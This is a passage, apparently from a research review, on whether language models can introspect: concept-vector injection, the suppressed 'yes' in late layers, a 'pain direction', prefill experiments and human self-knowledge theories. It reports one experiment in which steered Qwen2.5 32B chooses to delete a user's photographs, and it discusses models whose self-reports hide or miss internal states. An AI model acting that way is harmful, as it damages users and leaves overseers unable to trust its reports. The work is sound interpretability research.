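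Both models sometimes claimed that the other model had received an injection, but only when they had received one themselves. For injections in Qwen's later layers, these baseless claims were sometimes more common than its claims about itself. For injections in early layers, Qwen made far more claims about itself, with the gap reaching 51 percentage points at layer 25. Llama's largest gap was 15 points. Lederman and Mahowald took the early-layer gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states, in addition to making inferences from the text.

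The "Blood." experiment tested whether the models inferred everything from the text and were merely reluctant to attribute strange thoughts to others. If so, a model with no injection should find its own "Blood." suspicious and claim an injection, more readily than it would for another model. Instead, models with no injection never made the claim about themselves but sometimes made it about the other model. Injecting the matching vector could make them less likely to make it about the other model, as one would expect if the vector made "Blood." seem less odd.

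However, most of the original gap seems to come from the form of the prompt, not from whose state the question was about. The question about another model came after a long quoted conversation, whereas the question about the model itself came in a short live exchange. Lederman and Mahowald later wrote long versions of the question about the model itself, which introduced the transcript as a conversation "between a researcher and yourself". One also asked Qwen to answer from its "current internals". In early layers, Qwen claimed detections with these prompts about as rarely as it had for the other model.

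Lederman and Mahowald also tried a short question about another model. They addressed Qwen and a second speaker called Chat by name and asked Qwen whether it detected an injected thought in Chat. False claims about Chat were much more common than with the long prompt, but often still significantly rarer than Qwen's claims about itself. This gap supports direct access. However, chat models aren't trained on conversations that include a third speaker with its own role, and Lederman and Mahowald say in an appendix that they have lost confidence in their original interpretation. The abstract still says that the models have direct access, which is a stronger claim than the one they now hold.

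In another control, Qwen was given the usual set-up with an absurd question. It was told that on half the trials Donald Trump would inject a thought into a cow's mind, then asked whether he was doing so. Without an injection, Qwen always said no. With an injection at layer 30, it said yes 12% to 16% of the time, compared with 30% to 60% for the standard question about its own thoughts. An injection can therefore make Qwen agree to nonsense presented in the right format, even though it doesn't change Qwen's answers to most ordinary factual questions. The difference between the two rates can't be taken as a measure of detection, because Qwen's initial tendency to answer no probably differs between the two questions.

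### Pushing the model with words

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an unusual prompt. On some trials they injected a vector, and on others they did nothing. In a third condition, which they called "gaslight", they started the prompt with about twenty lines of text telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept, that it couldn't stop thinking about it and that nothing else mattered. This text may put the model in an unusual state, but they did not edit its activations directly.

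In one version, the model could say only whether the researcher had injected a thought. As in Lindsey's results, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B detected some injections and gave few false alarms, but they also claimed injections on the trials with the obsessive prompt. The table gives the share of trials on which three other models claimed an injection.

| Model | Nothing done | Vector injected | Obsessive prompt |
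|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to claim an injection when the experimenters had only given it strange instructions as when they had actually injected something. By the usual standard, it still looks like a cautious and fairly successful detector, because it never claims an injection on an ordinary trial.

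A model with only two options might reasonably choose "injected" for a thought that the prompt had put there. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version with a third option, that the researcher had manipulated the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and favoured the answer "injection" with one wording of the question, and did somewhat better with another.

| What the researchers did | Llama answered "nothing" | Llama answered "injection" | Llama answered "prompt manipulation" |
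|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama clearly detected the injections, but it attributed them to the prompt nearly as often as to an injection. It reported a manipulated prompt more often after an injection than after an actual manipulated prompt. When it reported a disturbance, it gave an injection as the cause on 52% of injection trials and 38% of manipulated-prompt trials, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3 for telling the two apart. Results varied a lot between concepts, so even this small difference may not be reliable.

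The experiment is good evidence that a model can answer yes in Lindsey's test without having recognised an injection, but weaker evidence about what the models can't do. The manipulation was written out in the prompt, yet Llama said on 55% of those trials that nothing had happened. It may not have understood that the question was about the obsessive lines. The best setting for Llama in the main test also injected the vector at layer 2 of about 80. A change so close to the input may act much like a change to the words, so a model might find it easier to distinguish an injection from a changed prompt if the injection came halfway through the network. Singh and colleagues accept that training could probably teach models to separate the two, and don't claim that the models lack introspection.

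### What sets off the alarm

These results leave three explanations for why a model correctly answers yes. The model may have an internal signal that responds to changes in its states but carries no information about their content. It may be sensitive to irregularity of any kind, including strange text. Or an injection may make it more likely to say yes to a question in this format.

A willingness to say yes explains the cow and some of the claims about other models, but not how the models in the previous section picked out an altered sentence, since that task didn't ask a yes-or-no question. A reader of the LessWrong post *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* reports a similar test, with an injection into one of five sentences, in which larger models were more accurate. The reader argues that a correct answer must imply genuine access to internal states. That goes too far, because the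 altered sentence may just stand out, as in the earlier tests, and a model can identify it without knowing what it now contains.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the best evidence that a model can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. In Gemma 3 27B, "gate" features in later layers push the model by default towards answering no when asked whether it detects an injection. An injection activates a very large number of "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it, and these suppress the gates. Restoring the top gates to their normal values during an injection reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%, while removing the features that most directly promoted yes made no meaningful difference. The model therefore answers yes largely because the injection suppresses its default no, which is a more specific process than a direct push towards yes.

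The circuit also shows how a model could detect an injection without identifying the concept. Some evidence carriers respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal phrases. They all act on the same gates, so later layers can't distinguish granite from bread by a lowered gate alone. The model identified concepts through a largely separate mechanism. To test this, the researchers started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and let it finish. Restoring the gates reduced correct names only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection was also best for injections in middle layers, whereas naming kept improving towards the late layers.

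This favours an alarm over a mere willingness to agree, but it doesn't show whether the alarm is specific to altered states or reflects a general sensitivity to irregularity. Gemma also claimed an injection on nearly half of the trials with an obsessive prompt. Researchers could measure whether that prompt turns down the same gates. If it does, the gates respond to something broader than injections, and the model's report would resemble Koriat's feeling of knowing, which relies on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer rather than on the answer itself.

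### Whether the content is really lost

Even 13.9% is far too high for blind guessing among 821 nouns, so the injected concept does affect what the model names. Training can increase this effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that permanently adding a single trained vector to Gemma raised the rate of both detecting and naming an injection by 54.7 percentage points on concepts that were not in the training data, with no false alarms, which would be impossible for a purely content-free system.

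However, as in Lindsey's example of "love", the injected vector makes the model more likely to say the word anyway. Qwen may detect that something is wrong, start to name a cause, and say "bread" because the "bread" vector makes that word more likely. The injection would have caused the correct name, but the name wouldn't have come from whatever triggered the detection. This fits the drop in correct names when Lederman and Mahowald switched off the late-layer injections.

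*Latent Introspection* partly avoids the problem, because it turned the injection off and then used the number the model favoured in a shuffled list to identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a vector's effects can persist without the model recognising them, and the *Latent Introspection* team accepts this limit.

A simple baseline would help interpret tests that ask the model to name the injected concept. Experimenters could inject the same vectors at the same settings and ask the model to name any word, without mentioning injected thoughts. If Qwen then said the injected concept 14% of the time, the vector's push towards that word would be enough to explain its 13.9% rate in the detection test. If it said the concept only 2% of the time, the push alone would not explain that rate, and asking about the injection would have made Qwen more likely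 to name the concept.

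## States that are present but not reported

In the 1970s, the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied D.B., a man who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation. He said he saw nothing in much of the left half of his visual field. Yet when they asked him to guess, he pointed to lights there and told horizontal from vertical lines far more accurately than chance would predict. Weiskrantz called this blindsight. Experiments on subliminal perception show a similar effect in people with undamaged brains. If the word "doctor" flashes on a screen for a few hundredths of a second and a pattern immediately covers it, they may deny having seen a word but recognise "nurse" slightly faster afterwards.

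Researchers disagree about what these denials mean. The information may have been unavailable for report, or the person may have had a faint impression that fell below their criterion for saying they saw something. Charles Eriksen raised this problem for research on subliminal perception in 1960, and others later raised it for blindsight.

Suppose an observer reports seeing a light on 5% of trials with a faint light and 0.1% of blank trials. If the observer says no so often only because of a strict criterion for saying yes, signal detection theory predicts that they would be right about 85% of the time when choosing which of two intervals contained the light. The same weak signal can therefore lead an observer to deny seeing nearly every light and still guess well.

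In 1997, Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this on G.Y., another patient with blindsight. Even after they allowed for his criterion, he was more sensitive in forced-choice tests than in yes-or-no tests. People with normal vision were about equally sensitive in both, so a strict criterion doesn't seem to explain all of G.Y.'s results. The philosopher Ian Phillips still argues that blindsight is poor conscious vision that patients are reluctant to call seeing. Neither side can trace the signal from the eye to the point where the patient forms an answer.

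Researchers can examine a model's computation to find out why it answered no after an injection. The trace of the injection may have faded before the answer, or it may have survived in a form that the answer doesn't depend on. The model may also have computed something close to a yes that later layers suppressed.

### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

*Latent Introspection* found signs of the last of these in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. The researchers injected a concept into layers 21 to 42 during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They read the probability of "yes" directly instead of sampling answers, so they could measure very small changes.

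With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the answers alone gave almost no evidence that the model had noticed anything. But the logit lens showed a clear difference inside the model. From about layer 48, injections made "yes" more likely. The difference peaked between layers 58 and 62, where "yes" came close to 100% under the best prompts, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

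Adding a document to the prompt raised the study's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, and its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.8%. The document explained how a model's earlier activations can influence its later ones, and it included the summary of Lindsey's paper. A more lenient criterion can't explain the improvement. If the model's sensitivity had stayed the same, that rise in false alarms would have raised the detection rate to only about 1%.

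The explanation itself probably didn't help the model. The researchers tried 24 prompts, combining four ways of asking the question with six choices of background text. The best prompt combined a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" with meaningless filler text. Its accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, was 84%, compared with 70% for the accurate question and the informative document. In Llama 3.3 70B, the informative document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%, largely because the model reported an injection on 97% of trials without one.

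Some of the change may also reflect general uncertainty. Injections barely affected answers to easy factual questions, but they shifted answers to confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids, towards "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length raised "yes" answers to the detection question by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors.

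To measure how well the model could identify the injected concept, the researchers asked it which of nine concepts they had injected and computed the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. This measures how much the choice reduces uncertainty about the concept. Guessing would give 0 bits, and perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The informative document raised the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

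The highest figure for any prompt was 1.66 bits, but choosing the best of many prompts probably overstates the model's ability. In a LessWrong post on an earlier version of the study, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues reported a best result of 1.36 bits from 16 prompts. Identification also varied widely between concepts. With the informative document, the model gave "programming" a probability of 99.7% when that concept was injected, but gave "bread" only 0.2% when bread was injected. The probability of "programming" was high in general, averaging 43% across all nine injections.

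These identification figures come from layer 62, and they also dropped in the last layers. The researchers had excluded the "no injection" option from this calculation, so the drop is a reason to doubt that the last layers specifically suppress claims about introspection. The researchers suggest that training may discourage claims to unusual abilities, that models may have learned from ordinary text that AI systems can't introspect, or that an unfamiliar question may trigger a default "no". They didn't test any of these explanations.

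### How Gemma's default "no" works

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* went further and found components that control the answer. Gates produce Gemma 3 27B's default "no", and evidence carriers suppress those gates. The researchers injected concepts at layer 37 of 62. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers, and they are most common in layer 38. Each responds to its own set of directions and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. The gates are in layers 45 to 61. They are most active when nothing is injected, and many become less active whether the researchers add the concept vector or subtract it.

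To test whether the carriers suppress the gates, the researchers returned the carriers to their normal levels during an injection. The activity of the most influential gate roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. They also copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, and the model then claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore influence the answer but don't determine it alone.

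The carriers suppressed this gate even for concepts that the model failed to detect. Gemma detected "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none, yet in both cases restoring the carriers made the gate more active. With "monuments", evidence of the injection reached a gate that controls the answer and pushed that gate in the right direction, but not far enough for the model to report the injection. This is the closest parallel so far to a person who has a faint impression and denies seeing anything. The parallel is partial because the gate's activity correlated only weakly with detection across concepts (−0.23), so other components must matter too.

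The evidence suggests that models learn to detect injections later in training, rather than detecting them from the start and then learning to deny them. The base version of Gemma showed no sensitivity to injections, and its gate responded much less to them. To find the stage at which detection appears, the researchers used the copies of OLMo 3.1 32B that its developers saved after each stage of training.

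Detection appeared with preference training. The model's developers used direct preference optimization, in which a model receives pairs of answers to the same request and learns to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The previous stage, supervised fine-tuning, only teaches a model to imitate good answers. To find out what mattered for detection, the researchers further trained the model from the supervised stage in several ways.

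| Further training | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| Preferring the better answer in each pair | +14.4 points |
| Preferring the worse answer in each pair | −21.8 points |

A negative figure means the model claimed injections more often when there were none. Training on pairs from any one subject area produced some detection, and no single area was necessary. Comparing answers seems to matter, because imitating the same preferred answers didn't work, but it isn't obvious why comparing answers on ordinary subjects should have this effect. Gemma's low rate of reporting injections is also partly connected with its tendency to refuse requests.

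The same study offers good evidence that Gemma could detect more than it normally reported. The bias vector, the single trained vector that helped Gemma name new concepts without false alarms, also raised its detection rate by 74.7 percentage points. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether an injection has taken place. The model must get that information from its own response to the injection, and the vector increases the effect of that response on its answer. The vector even helped with injections in later layers than its own.

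### The masked introspection protocol

Other open models give no sign in their answers that they detect changes to their activations. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight such models, with up to 15 billion weights, on questions from ordinary benchmarks. Each model processes a question once normally and once with its activations changed, then answers questions about whether anything changed, where, and what kind of change it was.

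The protocol compares these answers with three controls. In sham runs, the model gets the same questions without any intervention. In other runs, Ferrara adds a random vector, adjusted to disturb the model's next-word predictions as much as the real intervention does. Matching only the vector's length isn't enough, because a random vector of the same length usually disturbs the predictions less. In the text-only control, an unaltered copy of the model reads the text from the altered run and answers questions about it. If the altered model's answers are no better than the copy's, they could have come from reading the text.

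In the main comparison, the models' answers did not distinguish real interventions from sham runs. A randomly chosen altered run had a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham run 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half. Ferrara calculates that the true figure is within 0.15 percentage points of 50%. Yet probes trained on the same activations told the two kinds of run apart with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. After fine-tuning on this task, a version of Qwen2.5 7B classified all 200 test trials correctly.

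This is strong evidence that the yes-or-no answers were useless, but it doesn't show that the models were insensitive. A model that gives the same answer every time scores exactly 50%, whatever it could have detected with a different criterion. The original Qwen2.5 7B gave the same answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. However, its stated confidence was lower when there had been an intervention, and the altered run could be identified from confidence alone 64.7% of the time. Psychologists ask people for confidence ratings because a rating can reveal a weak signal even when the person answers "no".

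### A pain direction that models don't name

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) then used the protocol on a state that clearly affects behaviour. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. The name "pain direction" refers to the sentences they used to find it and does not imply that the models suffer.

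Ferrara added this direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. In a new turn, the model said whether anything had changed and chose from pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push and nothing. It answered twice, once with the pain direction present again in the activations for the earlier conversation and once with no vector anywhere. The text of the conversation was the same both times, including any odd words the model had written, so the difference between the two answers shows what the injected state adds to the report beyond the text.

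| Model | Times it named pain | Probe accuracy, pain or sadness | Probe accuracy from the text alone | Accuracy after training to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 1,440 | 100% | 58–62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 1,440 | 99–100% | 72–74% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 of 1,440 | 100% | 62–66% | 100% |

Llama reported pain four times, all with one combination of wording and dose. In the text-only version of the same 120 trials, it reported pain three times. The probes read the activations just before the model began its report, so the information was still present at that point. In the training experiment, the text was identical whichever direction Ferrara had injected, so the trained models could get the right answer only from their activations.

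The models also acted on the state. Ferrara asked Qwen2.5 32B to choose between a button that deletes the user's photographs and one that turns on a desk lamp. It never deleted the photographs without an injection, but it did so 80% of the time when the pain direction was injected, compared with 29% for sadness and 23% for a random direction. This resembles blindsight, in which people use information that they deny having. But the difference between pain and sadness disappeared when the other button did nothing.

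The models may have failed because the direction was no longer active while they wrote their reports, so Ferrara kept it active throughout the question and the answer. At about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, no model named pain in more than 1.9% of reports. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages that it was told someone else had written. The first figure therefore doesn't show that Llama successfully reported its own state.

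Another test exposed a weakness in the text-only control. At the highest dose, an unaltered model that read the steered answers as someone else's writing recognised pain in 15% to 79% of them, depending on which model wrote them. When a model saw its own altered answers in the text-only control, it almost never named pain, probably because the question was about the model itself rather than about a passage. A future model might therefore beat the text-only control while reporting nothing that an outside reader couldn't learn from its answers.

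"Pain" may also be the wrong name for the state. When Llama completed sentences ending in "I feel:" with the direction active, it often used words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but none of its 160 completions across all the tested directions and doses contained a word for physical pain. If the name is wrong, a model might reasonably avoid the option "pain", but that can't explain why Qwen2.5 32B answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. A trained habit of denying feelings doesn't explain the result either, because a version of Qwen2.5 7B without that habit usually reported a non-emotional pattern, whether or not there had been an injection.

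Other states had some influence on the answers. Ferrara gave the models a list of eleven options and measured how the injected state changed the probability of each. In Qwen2.5 7B at the highest dose, the probability of the correct option often rose more than that of any other for joy, calm, the ocean and music. The effect was clearest for calm, where this happened in 55% of tasks, compared with about 9% by chance. Pain and sadness had no such effect in any model. Some information about an injected state can therefore affect a model's answer, which makes the lack of an effect for pain harder to explain.

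### Representations that a model can put into words

A concept may also be present in more than one form, only one of which is available for report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the available form in Anthropic's Claude models. Their method is a refinement of the logit lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations at one token would change the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts:

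J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ small change in this layer)

J is a large table of numbers because each of the thousands of values in one layer can affect each value in the other. Multiplying a layer's activations by J, then applying the model's usual conversion into words, gives the words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later. J is averaged across contexts because a representation may lead to a word in one unusual context without generally being available for speech. This method is called the Jacobian lens, and the part of an activation that can be built from a few of the lens's word directions is called the J-space component.

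To test how the J-space component of a concept vector affects answers, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept vector into its J-space component, which held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the remainder. Before the model answered, they swapped one of these parts for the corresponding part of another item's vector, for instance replacing soccer with rugby. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect on the answer.

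The results were similar for injected thoughts. The J-space component of a concept vector led the model to report the concept nearly as often as the pure word directions did, while the remainder led to few reports even at several times the strength. The comparison is partly circular, because the lens was built from directions that make the model say words, and those directions would be expected to affect its reports. Still, the experiment shows that most of a concept vector can have little effect on what the model reports. A probe could read "rugby" perfectly from the other 93% of the vector without finding anything that the model could report.

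Whether a concept enters the J-space can also depend on the question. In one test, Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to supply the word, it chose a suitable adjective, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens. When asked to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared while it was still reading the passage. The model used the grammatical information in both cases, but put it in a form it could name only when the task required that. A state that seems unreportable may therefore become reportable when the model is asked a different question.

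The lens also shows that Claude's last few layers stop representing the ideas the model is working with and instead represent the next word it will produce. A similar change in Qwen could explain part of the fading "yes" in its last layers, without any mechanism for hiding introspection.

### Suppressed or never connected

Probes can't distinguish between these explanations, because a probe is a decoder that the experimenter adds to the model. A probe can perfectly recover the sum in the tiny adding network even though the network doesn't use it. A near-perfect probe for pain is equally compatible with the model suppressing a report and with it having no means of producing one. Even the photograph experiment doesn't settle this, since the state could influence the choice of button by a route not involved in reporting.

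Training a model to report a state can create the connection that the training is meant to reveal. One check is whether the trained model can report states that were not in its training examples. Ferrara trained models on six directions and tested them on five others. Llama named none of the new states, and Qwen named them in at most 6% of trials when asked with the wording used in training. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. That looks more like a learned association between particular vectors and labels than a general ability the models already had. However, the training never rewarded the new labels, so it may also have taught the models to stick to the old ones.

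Better evidence of suppression would be that reports become accurate, without further training, once whatever holds them back is removed. Reports would have to become more frequent when the state is present and stay rare when it is absent, because a general tendency to say yes would raise both rates. The bias vector in Gemma nearly provides such evidence. It was trained, but a constant vector is far less able to create a new connection than changes to the model's weights are, and it worked for new concepts. By this standard, the case for suppression is fairly good for Gemma's detection of injections and weak for the pain direction.

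To test for pain more directly, Ferrara proposes copying the measured change in activations from a run with the pain state into the report of a run without it. The same test should be run on a trained reporter, to confirm that the copied activations contain enough information for a correct answer. So far, Ferrara has tried only adding the pain direction at the last token before the report, and the models still rarely chose "pain". This result isn't decisive, because steering through a whole conversation may build up a different state than adding a vector at a single token does.

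Another test could use the method of Gurnee and colleagues to split the pain direction into its J-space component and the remainder. Experimenters could inject each at equal strength and have the model answer with a letter from a shuffled list, so that making the word "pain" more likely wouldn't help it answer correctly. If only the J-space component led to correct answers, the models would have a way to report pain that the original direction barely activates. If neither did, experimenters could look for gates like those in Gemma and see whether switching them off made the reports accurate.

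## Inner sense or interpretation of one's own output

A language model's correct report that it was thinking about bread may come from detecting the thought, or from rereading its own output and inferring what the thought must have been. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about which of these processes people use to report their own thoughts.

### How people might know their own minds

On the inner-sense view, a dedicated process monitors a person's mental states directly. David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), described introspection as the brain scanning itself. He thought the scanner was separate from the state it scanned, so introspection could be wrong, as eyesight can. He later gave the example of a lorry driver who "comes to" after many miles and can't remember driving them. The driver must have seen the road, but for a while nothing in him was monitoring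 his perception. William Lycan, in *Consciousness and Experience* (1996), replaced the scanner with attention mechanisms that relay information about what is happening elsewhere in the mind.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave a more specific version in *Mindreading* (2003). They treat a belief as a stored representation, such as "there is milk in the fridge". In their account, a monitoring mechanism copies it, puts "I believe that" in front and stores the result as a new belief. They argue that this mechanism is separate from the system people use to understand each other. As evidence, they cite people with autism who can report their own thoughts but struggle to understand other people's, and people with schizophrenia who seem to show the opposite pattern.

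Gilbert Ryle rejected any such inner process in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others, by noticing what they say and do. The psychologist Daryl Bem developed this idea into a theory of attitudes, in which people infer their attitudes from their behaviour when their internal cues are weak or ambiguous. For example, someone asked whether he likes brown bread may say that he must, since he is always eating it.

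Peter Carruthers defends self-interpretation in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) but allows it to draw on much more evidence. In his theory, people use a single faculty to read other minds and their own. It has access to anything sensory, including silent speech, mental images and bodily feelings, but not to beliefs or decisions themselves. Someone who silently says "I'll have the soup" interprets those words as a decision to have the soup. Carruthers disputes Nichols and Stich's reading of the evidence on autism and schizophrenia, because his theory predicts that the ability to read other minds and the ability to read one's own should fail together.

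Gareth Evans suggested in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people often find out what they believe by thinking about the world, rather than by observing their behaviour or their minds. Someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war considers the same facts she would consider to decide whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this into the rule "If p, believe that you believe that p." Anyone who follows the rule gets the right answer, because concluding that p is true involves believing it.

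### Why behaviour could not decide

Each account can explain both accurate and mistaken reports. If people have an inner sense, they are right when it works and wrong when it fails or when they guess without using it. Nichols and Stich can accept most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings, because the mechanism they propose detects current states, while the shoppers had to explain what caused a choice. If people interpret themselves, they are right when their evidence is good and wrong when it is misleading. If they answer by looking at the world, they can make mistakes by looking at the wrong part of it, such as a photograph that someone has swapped.

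An experiment by Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith (1959) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. They paid students either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that a dull task was enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger and Carlsmith thought that lying for so little had made the students uncomfortable enough to change their opinion of the task. Bem thought the students had noticed themselves praising the task for almost nothing and concluded that they must have liked it. He described the situation to outside observers, who guessed the same pattern of ratings.

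The observers' success shows that the students could have reached their ratings by interpretation, but not that they did. To find out, a researcher would have to change a student's attitude without changing anything the student had said, done or silently thought.

### Holding the text fixed

Experimenters can get much closer to this with a language model, because its own words re-enter as visible input. They can run the same text twice, including everything the model supposedly wrote, and change the activations in only one of the runs. If the model works out its report from the text alone, then

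P(report | text, state 1) = P(report | text, state 2)

for any two states. If it monitors its state, the two probabilities should differ, and the report should match the state.

Sampling temperature can affect a report only through the text. When Gemini correctly concluded that its temperature was low, it first listed the features of text written at high and low temperatures, then compared them with its recent answers, which is very close to Ryle's method. At a high temperature, it had plenty of evidence in its own strange grammar, but it denied having a temperature setting at all. Comșa and Shanahan explicitly align their definition of introspection with accounts in which people apply their theory of other minds to themselves.

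A difference between the two runs would show that the model wasn't only interpreting the text, but it wouldn't establish inner sense. The state might affect the report directly, without anything monitoring it, as when a vector for "love" makes the model say "love". The model also has access to earlier text only through its activations, so an experimenter who changes them may change how the model reads the text, and the model may then interpret it as usual.

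| How the model produces its report | Same text, different state | How to test it further |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets its visible words | No change | See whether an outside reader does as well |
| Interprets internal evidence too | Report can change | Disable the components it uses to understand others |
| Follows Byrne's rule | Report changes only if its view of the world does | Ask about the world as well as the belief |
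| Monitors the state | Report changes to match the state | Ask different questions about the same state |
| Responds by a direct route | Report changes | Ask a question whose answer the vector doesn't favour |

The fixed-text test is therefore much stronger evidence against Ryle and Bem than against Carruthers, who could treat a planted thought as something like silent speech. Byrne's rule needs a separate test. Suppose an intervention makes a model report that it believes Rome is the capital of France. If the model still answers "Paris" when asked what the capital of France is, it isn't following the rule.

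### Words put in a model's mouth

In Ferrara's text-only comparisons, a pain state had almost no effect on what models reported, but in an experiment by Lindsey, a different kind of state did have an effect. The experiment used prefilling, which lets a user write the beginning of the model's reply. The model then continues as if the words were its own.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, such as one about a crooked painting, and asked what word they thought of while reading it, then filled in their answer with a random word, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically said it was an accident.

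In the main condition, Lindsey also added the "bread" vector to the activations for the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. The conversation was identical, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word more often. It also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one example, the reason was plausible and the model stuck to it. In another, the model seemed to recognise that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew its claim.

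Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words. Claude Sonnet 4, again the grader, judged whether each reply disowned the word. A reply that first accepted the word and then retreated did not count as disowning it. Three further tests addressed simpler explanations:

- Injecting a vector for some other word didn't have the same effect, so the injected concept had to match the word.
- Injecting the "bread" vector during the later question didn't work either, so the concept had to be present before the word.
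- The model could still copy out the original sentence during an injection, so the vector hadn't simply overwritten the text.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1, though many other Claude models showed it to some degree. In Opus 4.1, it peaked with injections slightly over halfway through the layers. Injections about two thirds of the way through, which had worked best for detecting injected thoughts, did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities use different mechanisms, which counts against a single inner sense that monitors everything.

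The experiment resembles studies of choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they didn't make. But people usually accepted the swapped photograph, while the models usually rejected the inserted word. This doesn't mean that models know their choices better, because the tests were different. Both photographs had been real options, whereas "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Johansson and colleagues also asked people why they had chosen the face, which assumes that they had chosen it, while Lindsey's question allowed the model to deny having chosen the word.

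The manipulations differ too. The Swedish researchers changed the outcome but not the person's original preference, whereas Lindsey changed the outcome and then planted a state that fitted it. A closer human parallel is an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley (1999), in which a participant and an accomplice together moved a cursor over pictures of small objects. The participant heard a word such as "swan" through headphones, and the accomplice forced the cursor to stop on the swan. Participants felt more strongly that they had intended the stop when they heard the word a few seconds before it than when they heard it half a minute before or just afterwards.

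Wegner and Wheatley took this as evidence that people infer an intention when a matching thought comes just before an action. Opus 4.1 might be making the same inference. If so, it has some access to an earlier internal state, but its claim that it meant to say "bread" is an interpretation of that state. The claim is also partly false, because the experimenter wrote the word. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the internal state influences the report, but no evidence that this influence makes reports more accurate.

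### What the model compares

A model doesn't need access to an intention to disown "bread" in the first place, because the word plainly doesn't fit the sentence. Models also use clues in the text to recognise words they didn't write in other settings. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a mismatch in style was the main influence on whether models flagged a passage. In Lindsey's experiment, only the change caused by the injection counts as evidence about internal states.

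That change could come from a simple comparison. Suppose the model stores the sentence as (0, 3) and represents "bread" as (1, 0). It measures their match by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results, which gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0. Injecting the "bread" vector at strength 2 changes the stored sentence to (2, 3), and the match rises to 2. Injecting another word's vector, (0, 1), at the same strength gives (0, 5), and the match stays at 0. Injecting "bread" after the word has appeared doesn't change the stored sentence, so the match also stays at 0.

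A model that accepts words with a high match would therefore give the pattern Lindsey found. Lindsey proposes a similar mechanism, in which attention heads compare the word with the model's earlier prediction of what it would say. The "bread" vector doesn't favour the words "I meant to", so this is more than a direct push towards an answer. But the comparison could work without the model representing anything as its own intention.

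The model might also be judging whether "bread" is a reasonable response to the sentence, which the injection may have made seem related to bread. The model's ability to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, since it may copy from early layers and judge meaning in later ones. Experimenters could test this by telling the model that someone else read the sentence and said "bread", then asking whether that person meant it. If the injection makes the model just as likely to say yes, its answer about itself needn't involve its own intentions.

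In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer. Some questions were open, such as a request to think of a food, and others were specific, such as a request to describe haggis. A transformer stores numbers for each token it reads and uses them when processing later tokens. After the model had answered, the researchers replaced the stored numbers for one question with those for the other. They didn't change the answer or the activations the model had computed while writing it.

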